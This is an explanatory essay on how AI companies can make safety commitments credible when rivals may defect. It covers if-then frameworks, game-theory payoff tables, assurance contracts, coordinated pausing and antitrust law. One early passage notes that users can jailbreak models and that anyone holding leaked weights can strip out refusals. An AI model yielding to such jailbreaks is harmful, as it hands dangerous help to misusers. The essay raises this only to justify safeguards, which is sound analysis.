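# Writing AI safety commitments that stay credible when competitors defect

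## Safety frameworks and why rivals can undermine a promise

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test its most advanced models for, and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers risks of "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and they still mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a line and when to rewrite the policy. Outsiders therefore worry that a company might promise caution while it is easy to be cautious, then reconsider once a competitor pulls ahead.

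### If-then commitments

Safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI must then protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) to a set security standard, and have working safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. A higher threshold,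 "Critical", covers among other things a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

Karnofsky's primer explains why the promise needs both security and misuse safeguards. Users can "jailbreak" a model, persuading it to answer dangerous requests it was trained to refuse, so a company needs safeguards beyond that training. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals, so the model's good behaviour on the company's website offers little protection if the weights leak.

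Such a promise is attractive partly because people can agree on it without agreeing on when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a year away expects the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than some testing.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The 2025 text of its safety framework goes further, calling for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate standards. But OpenAI acted without having concluded that Astra had reached that level, and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the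 company kept its promise in full. This problem is not unique to OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, found the commitments so vague that readers would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them.

### From one company to an industry

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish frameworks too. In the pledge, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below the company's thresholds. They also promised to explain publicly any change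 of approach. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover competitors that had not signed.

By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Several Seoul signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each company still chooses its own thresholds.

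An if-then commitment has one condition, which concerns the company's own model. The commitment is unilateral, meaning that the company makes it regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company as "unilaterally adopting" its policy, and a footnote in the 2023 text ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

Rivals still matter, because their conduct affects both how much a developer loses by delaying and how much the delay improves safety. The developer loses more when a competitor uses the time to win customers and researchers. The delay also does less for safety, since a safeguard that withholds dangerous help from users achieves little if a competitor's unprotected model offers the same help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now makes this argument. If one developer paused while others went on, "the developers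 with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause alone, added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### What makes a promise credible

A promise is credible if its audience expects the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. Every lab will keep a promise to run tests it would have run anyway, so keeping that promise doesn't show whether the lab would keep a harder one.

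The classic account of how to make a costly promise believable is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to him, so the announcement carries no weight. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to believe him, even though his character hasn't changed, because he would now lose money by going back on his word.

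Companies seldom make bets of that kind. They pledge their reputations instead, which Schelling argued works only if both the pledge and the outcome are public, because nobody can punish a retreat that nobody sees. If the negotiation offers a way to make the result impossible to compare with the original position, the committed party has an "out", and its mere availability weakens the commitment. A party that has decided to give way will also want an excuse, "preferably a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". Schelling noticed a flaw in the house buyer's bet as well, since the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer. A safety framework has a worse version of this flaw when only the company's own leadership enforces it, because the party that can grant the release is also the one that wants it.

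Schelling's analysis applies only partly to safety commitments. In his account, a threat succeeds when the threatener never has to carry it out, whereas a promise to add safeguards protects people only if the company keeps it and bears the expense.

Good intentions can run into a problem economists call time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker who correctly foresees the future and does the best thing at every moment can still get a worse result than one bound by a rule. In the paper's example, society would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, the best course is to build dams and levees to protect them. People foresee this and build. A government can't stop them merely by announcing that it will provide no flood protection, because they can work out what it will want to do later.

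The mathematics is short. Write S for society's goal, π₁ and π₂ for the policy in two successive periods, and x₁ and x₂ for what the public does in each. A policymaker who waits until the second period and then does what is best will choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

For the plan that is best from the outset, the left-hand side has a further term:

∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁].

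The policy people expect later affects what they do in the first period. By the second period they have already acted, so the policymaker no longer needs to consider that effect and has a sound reason to depart from the plan. Kydland and Prescott insist that short-sightedness is not the cause.

A lab that promises to pause is in much the same position. When it makes the promise, it wants safety-minded researchers to join it, governments to trust it, and rivals to copy it. By the time the dangerous model arrives some years later, they have all made their decisions, so the lab already has the benefits of its promise and faces only the drawbacks of keeping it. This can happen even if its leaders meant the promise when they made it.

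A promise can be credible without being rigid. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses the example of flood relief to explain that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances, provided the policymaker fixes them beforehand. Never giving flood relief is one rule, and giving it above a stated water level is another. By the same reasoning, a lab that writes down in advance what it will do if rivals go ahead is following a rule, while a lab that decides afterward is using its discretion, even if it ends up doing the same thing.

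The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways a government can make its word believable. It can tie its hands by taking a public stand, so that it will lose support if it later backs down. Or it can sink costs by spending money now, for instance on mobilising troops, that it won't get back whatever happens. Tying hands gives the government a new reason not to back down later, whereas sinking costs only shows that it cares enough to spend the money. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but at a greater risk of war, because a leader who would lose support by retreating will find it hard to do so if the other side refuses to yield.

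Labs tie their hands when they publicly pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, observe that Anthropic's pledge raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Labs also sink costs when they hire a security team and build filters for dangerous content. Unlike in the military case, this early spending changes a lab's later choice, because a safeguard that already works is cheap to keep running and the lab would therefore gain less from breaking its promise.

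### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

How much a lab would gain by breaking its promise depends on what the other labs do, and game theory has two standard models of this situation. Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to wait until safeguards are ready or go ahead without them. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B goes ahead |
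|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 12, 12 | 0, 14 |
| **A goes ahead** | 14, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B holds back, A gains 2 by going ahead (14 against 12). If B goes ahead, A gains 10 by doing the same (10 against 0). A does better by going ahead in either case, and so does B, so both finish with 10 when each could have had 12 if both had held back. Good information about the rival does not help, because A still gains by going ahead even when it is certain that B will hold back.

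| Stag hunt | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 12, 12 | 0, 9 |
| **A goes ahead** | 9, 0 | 5, 5 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Lab A does best by holding back if lab B holds back, and by going ahead if B goes ahead. Both outcomes are stable. Neither lab wants to go ahead if its rival holds back, but each fears being the only one to hold back.

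The second table subtracts 5 from a lab's payoff whenever that lab goes ahead. A reputational penalty of 5 is therefore enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as long as both labs face it. If B never promised anything, or has no reputation for caution to lose, its payoffs stay as they were in the first table, and it goes ahead whatever A does. A expects this and breaks its promise, because it gets 5 by going ahead and 0 by holding back.

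Even when both labs are exposed to the penalty, A needs to be quite confident that B will hold back. Let p be the chance that B does. Holding back is worth 12p to A, and going ahead is worth 9p + 5(1 − p), so A should hold back only if p is above 62.5%. More rivals make this harder. If a single defector removes the benefit of restraint for everyone, and each of five rivals independently holds back with a probability of 90%, the chance that all five do is 59%. That is below the threshold, so A should go ahead.

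Which table describes AI competition depends on disputed facts. One is how much a company gains from being alone in front. If the first company to automate its own research would keep its lead for good, a company gains a great deal by going ahead while others wait, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a lead of some months brings a few months' extra revenue, a modest penalty outweighs it. Another is who suffers when things go wrong. A lab that believes its own unprotected model could cause a disaster that ruins the lab too has its own reason to wait, at least while others are waiting. A third is whether customers and regulators punish a company that cuts corners, or customers simply buy the better model.

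The answer also seems to depend on the safeguard. Reviewing two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had implemented its "ASL-3" protections alone and at reasonable cost. These are mainly filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security for model weights. Some other companies adopted similar filters. When safeguards cost no more than this, the temptation to defect looks small. But the company also cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. The threat of any plausible loss of reputation would not be enough to make a company provide that level of security alone.

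Companies' own statements are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic's current policy commits it to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A lab in a stag hunt would make this commitment sincerely, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could make it too, without expecting to have to act on it, as long as it expected the others not to comply.

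### What a promise is worth at 2, 10 and 5

The same figures describe the choice facing one lab as it decides what to promise. The lab gains 2 by going ahead without safeguards if rivals hold back, and 10 if they do not. It loses 5 in reputation if it breaks a promise.

Suppose first that the lab promises to hold back no matter what its rivals do. If they hold back, the lab would gain 2 and lose 5 by breaking its word, so it keeps the promise. If they go ahead, it would gain 10 and lose 5, so it breaks the promise. An audience that knows these numbers will believe the promise only for the case where rivals hold back, however absolute the wording.

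Suppose instead that the lab makes a conditional commitment, promising to hold back only as long as rivals do. The lab keeps this promise whenever it applies, for the same reason as before, and the audience can believe the whole promise. But once rivals go ahead, the lab no longer has to hold back, and the promise doesn't protect anyone from the lab's models.

| What the lab has promised | Net gain from going ahead if rivals hold back | Net gain from going ahead if rivals go ahead |
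|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2, so it goes ahead | +10, so it goes ahead |
| To hold back always, penalty 5 | −3, so it holds back | +5, so it breaks the promise |
| To hold back always, penalty 12 | −10, so it holds back | −2, so it holds back |
| To hold back if rivals do, penalty 5 | −3, so it holds back | +10, and it breaks no promise |

With a penalty of 5, a lab will have safeguards in place if its rivals hold back and not otherwise, whether its promise is absolute or conditional. But if rivals don't hold back, a lab that made the absolute promise will also be caught breaking its word, and its next promise will be worth less. So anyone who prefers the absolute wording has to believe that the penalty is, or at least might be, higher than 10.

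The penalty for breaking the promise might be as high as 12. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a company can raise the penalty by publicizing its pledge more widely or writing it into contracts. At 12, the absolute promise holds in both cases and, unlike the conditional one, keeps safeguards on the lab's models while everyone else is racing. But the lab ends with 0 where it could have had 10. The promise may also make rivals more likely to race, because a rival that is sure the lab will hold back regardless can go ahead alone and get 14.

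If the lab will match whatever the rival does, the same rival can expect 12 for holding back and 10 for going ahead, so it would rather hold back. This is the best argument for conditional promises, because the condition gives the rival a reason to be careful that an absolute promise would not. The incentive works only if the lab notices quickly when the rival goes ahead. If the rival can go ahead unseen for more than half the period, earning 14 until the lab responds and 10 afterwards, its average rises above 12 and it no longer has a reason to hold back.

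The condition also gives the lab an "out" in Schelling's sense, because the lab can falsely announce that its rivals are not holding back. It gains 2 from the announcement and loses 5 only if someone shows it to be false, so it benefits on average when the chance of exposure is below 40%. A conditional promise is fully credible only to an audience that can check the condition. For AI development, that would mean knowing a good deal about what happens inside several competing companies.

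Between the two kinds of promise, a lab can commit to a floor, a level of safeguards it will never go below, whatever rivals do. If dropping below some modest set of protections would gain the lab only 4 even when everyone else is going ahead, and breaking the promise would lose it 5 in reputation, it keeps the promise whether or not rivals hold back. Anthropic's current policy includes something similar, a commitment to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The company had been running those protections since May 2025, so it had already paid much of the expense. A floor set this way can include only safeguards that the lab would lose more reputation by dropping than it would gain, and these may fall far short of what the danger requires.

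## Assurance contracts, promises that bind only if others join

Some safeguards are too costly for a lab to include in a floor, but it might adopt them if it knew its rivals would too. An assurance contract is meant to give it that confidence by binding its signers only once enough labs have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

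*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that will flood unless its people build a dike six feet high. Residents might not help for two reasons. They may expect too few others to join, so that their effort would be wasted on a dike that ends up too low, or they may expect the others to finish the job without them. An assurance contract removes the first reason, since work begins only if enough people turn up. Whether it removes the second depends on how many people the contract requires.

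### Five labs and one safeguard

Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. Adopting it costs a lab 3 and gives every lab, including the adopter, a benefit of 1, perhaps by reducing the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry.

| Other labs that adopt | Payoff if this lab adopts | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
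| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

In this five-player prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by 2 if it doesn't adopt, whatever the others do, because it saves 3 and loses only 1. So no lab adopts, and each gets 0 when it could have had 2.

A contract that takes effect only if all five labs sign removes the risk of being the only adopter, with a payoff of −2. If the other four have signed, signing brings the contract into force and raises the lab's payoff from 0 to 2. If any of the others has refused, signing makes no difference. No lab can free-ride, because refusing stops the safeguard for everyone.

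Signing is therefore safe, but the labs may still not sign. Once two of them have refused, neither can bring the contract into force alone, so neither has a reason to reconsider. In 27 of the 32 possible combinations of signing and refusing, no lab could do better by changing only its own choice, and the safeguard comes into force in just one of those 27.

Tabarrok added a small burden to signing, such as the walk to the town hall. For a lab, this might be legal fees or having to reveal its plans. The only stable outcomes are then that everyone signs or nobody does. If the burden lowers a lab's payoff by 0.1 and success is worth 2, a lab should sign when it sees more than a 5% chance that all the others will. A lab that thinks each of its four rivals is equally likely to sign or refuse should therefore sign, because the chance that all four sign is 6.25% if they decide independently. In the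 two-lab stag hunt of the previous section, a lab needed to be 62.5% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The contract requires much less trust, but it fails if everybody knows that a particular lab will refuse.

### Letting one lab stay out

The obvious remedy is to let the contract take effect when four labs have signed. If one stays out, each signer gets 4 − 3 = 1, which is still better than nothing. (With a threshold of three, the signers would get 0, so they would have no reason to bother.)

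But a lower threshold brings back free-riding. A lab gains 1 by being the fourth to sign, but if four others have already signed, it gets 2 by joining them and 4 by staying out. Five different groups of four labs could make the contract succeed, and each lab prefers the group that excludes it.

Suppose the labs can't settle who that will be, and each signs with the same probability p. A lab is then indifferent between signing and refusing when

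4p³(1 − p) × 1 = p⁴ × 2.

The left side is the chance that exactly three of the other four labs sign, multiplied by the lab's gain of 1 from completing the contract. The right side is the chance that all four sign, multiplied by the lab's loss of 2 from joining when it could have stayed out. The solution is p = 2/3, which makes the chance that at least four of the five labs sign 112/243, or 46%. So a contract that needs only four of the five labs may still fail more often than it succeeds.

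### Paying the signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract addresses the fear that too few others will sign. An organiser offers a contract to N people. If at least K sign, each signer pays the organiser S, and the organiser supplies a public good worth V to each person. If fewer than K sign, the organiser pays each signer F.

When K = N, a person who refuses to sign gets 0. A person who signs gets V − S if everyone else signs and F if anyone else refuses. Signing is therefore the better choice in both cases as long as V is larger than S and F is larger than zero. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, which gives the contract its name.

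For the five labs, V is 5 (a benefit of 1 from each adopter) and S is 3. Let F be 0.5. The table gives a lab's payoff from signing, then its payoff from refusing, under each of the three contracts.

| Other labs that sign | All five required | Four required | All five required, with a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 or 0 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 0 |
| 3 | 0 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 |
| 2 or fewer | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 |

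Signing is always strictly better only in the last column. There, all five labs sign, so the organiser never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compared this with guarantees for bank deposits, which prevent bank runs by assuring savers that they would get their money back after one.

The bonus doesn't stop free-riding when the contract needs fewer than all the labs to sign. If it needs four labs out of five and pays signers a bonus if it fails, outcomes in which too few sign are no longer stable, but a lab still does better by staying out while the other four sign. Tabarrok proved that, in general, when a contract needs K signers from a group of N people and K is less than N, exactly K people sign.

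He also found that the contract works less well when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the good. In a large group whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the organiser makes the most money by requiring about half the members to sign, and the contract then succeeds only half the time. The bonus also has to be about as large as the price, and the organiser will often have to pay it. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this problem as the main reason to doubt that such contracts could raise much money, because organisers can seldom identify a large group who all value the good above some minimum.

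An organiser of a contract among AI labs would face a severe version of that problem, because labs have strong reasons to hide how much a safeguard would cost them. The organiser would also need a lot of money to offer a bonus that a large AI company would notice. Good publicity might be a cheaper bonus. If the organiser publishes the list of signers even when the contract fails, the labs that signed get some credit and everyone can see who refused. But a lab that is sure the contract will fail can then earn the credit without intending to do anything.

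### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

People aren't as selfish as these models assume, though many come close. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token paid into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each group member, or 1.6 in total, so the contributor lost 0.6. The students filled in a table stating how much they would pay in for each possible average contribution by the other three. The table determined the real payment for one randomly chosen member of each group, so students who overstated their contributions to look generous risked losing tokens.

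Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, whatever the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others' contributions rose, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others' average. If everyone in a group gives slightly less than the last average, contributions will drift towards zero.

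This matters for labs that loosely promise to be careful if others are. If the heads of five labs resembled those students, the chance that none of them was a free-rider would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A contract that requires all five signatures doesn't depend on goodwill in this way, because even a selfish lab benefits from signing.

Refund bonuses have some experimental support. The economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested them in 2017 and found that they increased the provision of public goods, according to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). Tabarrok, who has since worked with both economists, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work in the laboratory, but he invented the mechanism and so is not a neutral judge. In laboratory experiments, however, the experimenter sees every contribution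 and enforces every contract, which nobody yet does for AI labs.

Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler proposed and tested another design, the binary conditional contribution mechanism. Each participant states the smallest total number of contributors at which they would contribute, and the mechanism selects the largest group whose conditions are all met. In their experiments, it brought in more contributions than simply asking people to give.

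This kind of contract suits parties that meet repeatedly. Suppose four of the five labs set their threshold at four signers and the fifth refuses to sign. The four adopt the safeguard and get 1 each, while the fifth gets 4. In the next round, the four can raise their threshold to five. If the fifth refuses again, the contract lapses and it gets 0, so it has a reason to sign and get 2. Each of the four loses 1 for every round they wait for it. Labs already revise their frameworks every year or so, and they could restate their thresholds at the same time.

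### An assurance contract that states have signed

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a carefully drafted assurance contract in American election law. Member states agree to give all their presidential electors to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once those states together have a majority of the electors, at least 270. National Popular Vote (2026), the group that campaigns for the compact, counted 18 states and the District of Columbia as members after the elections of November 2026. Together they have 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the threshold.

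The campaign named five more states that might join in 2027: Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona, which have 61 votes between them. The compact could reach its threshold without any one of the smaller three, but not without Pennsylvania's 19 votes or Michigan's 15, so those two states can't rely on the others to bring it into force.

The Vermont Legislature's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* settles several questions that AI companies tend to leave open. Members must enact the agreement "in substantially the same form", so a state can't join with a weaker version. Under another article in the Vermont statutes, the compact governs an election only if its members have a majority on July 20 of that year. A state may leave, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term has no effect until the next president or vice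 president has qualified. This prevents a state from seeing that its preferred candidate is losing and dropping out in time to change the result.

The National Popular Vote campaign argues in *9.25 Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* that the compact's exit rule would hold because an interstate compact is a legally binding contract, and the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. No court has had to decide this because the compact has never taken effect. A lab's published framework usually has no rule against leaving at the critical moment and no contract behind it.

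The compact also shows how long such an arrangement can take to bind its members. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and nearly two decades later no member has yet had to do anything. An arrangement that slow is of little use for AI, where the leading models change every few months.

Once members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact have 270 electoral votes, they decide the presidential election whatever the other states do. A group of AI labs would find it hard to set a threshold that gives them the same control, because four careful labs can't decide what happens to everybody if a fifth is reckless.

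### From dikes and elections to AI labs

Tabarrok limited his analysis to all-or-nothing goods, such as a dike that must reach a certain height, and goods whose right size people can work out beforehand. Safety precautions are different because a lab can test for two weeks or ten, and can monitor all of its internal use of a model or only half. If costs and benefits in the five-lab example are proportional to the precautions taken, a signer that does 10% less than it promised saves 0.3 in costs and loses 0.1 in benefits, so every signer has an incentive to do slightly less. A contract between labs would therefore have to name a standard that a lab either meets or fails on a given date, much as the compact counts its members on July 20.

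Labs also care about their position relative to one another. If they start level, the contract that needs all five signatures keeps them level whether it succeeds or fails. Under the contract that needs four, each signer finishes 3 points behind the holdout. If a lab loses more than a third of a point in value for every point it trails the leader, the signers would rather have had no contract. But labs don't start level, and an agreement to slow down tends to preserve the existing order. A lab in third place that expects to be first within a year may lose far more from it than the 3 points in the example.

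An assurance contract solves the problem of getting labs to start, but their compliance has to be checked separately. Suppose all five sign, the contract takes effect, and one lab quietly drops the safeguard. It now gets 4 instead of 2, the same as it would have got by free-riding with no contract. Tabarrok assumed that somebody could enforce the contract. If a lab that is caught loses 5, as in the previous section, it will stay honest only if the chance of being caught is above 40%.

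The labs that matter most may never sign. If five labs sign and a sixth releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, the sixth destroys part of the benefit the others created. Each signer still gives up 3 for a benefit that would have been worth 5, so the signers lose by carrying on if the outsider destroys more than 40% of it. An outsider may do little damage to the benefit of a safeguard against theft of a lab's own weights, but it may destroy nearly all the benefit of a filter that keeps users from getting help with a weapon.

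A contract can allow for this by releasing its signers if a capable outsider appears. But outsiders can then end the agreement, and every signer gains what Schelling calls an "out."

### Proposals to slow down together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed the best-known scheme of this kind for AI. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

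The scheme comes in four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under stated conditions, which is close to an assurance contract. In the third, a single auditor tests every participant's models. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Coordinated pausing gives a lab less reason to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities than the if-then commitments in today's frameworks do. A lab that reports a dangerous capability under its own framework stops alone and loses ground, whereas under coordinated pausing its rivals stop too. The arrangement is weakest when a rival is behind and thinks the pause unnecessary, because that rival has to stop over another lab's model.

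For some time, lab leaders mostly explained why they couldn't slow down alone. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, one of its executives said, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

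The statement commits nobody, but it can still be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. In the game where all five must sign, a lab that expects others to refuse will refuse too, and Tabarrok pointed out that any failure of common knowledge can destroy the good outcome. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

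On 12 September Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, regardless of what its rivals did. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which he said would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

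The heads of the other leading labs answered within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would match the promise about evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

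The promise about evaluators is the most concrete part of this exchange. One lab went first with a fairly easy measure that others could copy, and a rival said it would do so. The four men endorsed slowing down only in general terms. They didn't say how many labs must join, what each would do or when it would begin, and a contract must specify all three. As Berkowitz observed, it was unclear whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant.

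Amodei did state a limit. He wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This resembles a release condition, with the advantage that people could in principle estimate the lead. But the labs would make the estimate themselves, and they have an interest in a low one whenever they want to speed up.

He has been more sceptical about a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called it "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added, without any condition about rivals, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On 6 December he wrote that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He rated the chances of China joining as "very low" but thought the attempt worthwhile,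 according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

In terms of the five-lab example, Amodei has offered to sign a contract that needs everybody's signature, including that of the party he thinks least likely to sign. The offer may well be sincere, but he risks little by making it, as with any promise whose condition looks unlikely to be met. Outsiders would learn more from an offer to join once a specific, reachable group of labs had joined, since the lab might have to keep it.

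### The antitrust objection

An assurance contract among competitors is subject to Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction.

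In the complaint, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They say slower progress makes their AI subscriptions worth less, but they don't object to a company that slows down on its own.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements, as Stan (2026) described in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as its acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the plaintiffs cite both remarks as signs that the companies knew the risk. This is a problem for anyone drafting a conditional commitment, because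 publishing a promise and specifying exactly how it depends on rivals makes it more credible but also makes it look like half of an agreement.

AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is that the leading companies want to keep challengers out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company proposing to slow the race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request a ruse and proposed another way to organise safety talks.

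This objection is serious because a sincere slowdown and a cartel would both preserve the leaders' positions and could look much alike from outside. Outsiders could tell them apart more easily if the agreement specified what the labs must do with the extra time, ended on a fixed date, and let any newcomer join on the same terms.

Some lawyers think the companies need no antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes, which vary in protection and oversight, leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated whether present law can already recognise genuine, narrowly drawn safety cooperation or the agencies need to give clearer guidance.

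Precedent suggests that safety alone may be a weak legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Labs that justified a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

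An agreement about safeguards would probably carry less antitrust risk for the labs than an agreement to limit the rate of progress. If five labs agree to meet a security standard before they release a certain kind of model, each can still build as fast as it likes and compete on how quickly it meets the standard. A limit on the rate of progress directly removes some of that competition. The labs could also lobby together for a law, which US courts have long allowed competitors to do. A lab that slows down because a statute requires it has made no agreement with its rivals.

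## Conditional pledges in arms control

Antitrust law does not constrain states, and for at least a century they have made arms pledges that depend on what their rivals do. Some of these pledges held for decades. Others failed because nobody had settled whose conduct counted, or because nobody could prove that the condition had been met.

### Poison gas and the right to reply in kind

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their manufacture. Its parties agree only "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that these words made the ban a contract. A state could use gas in retaliation for a gas attack, and the ban did not cover use against an enemy that had never joined.

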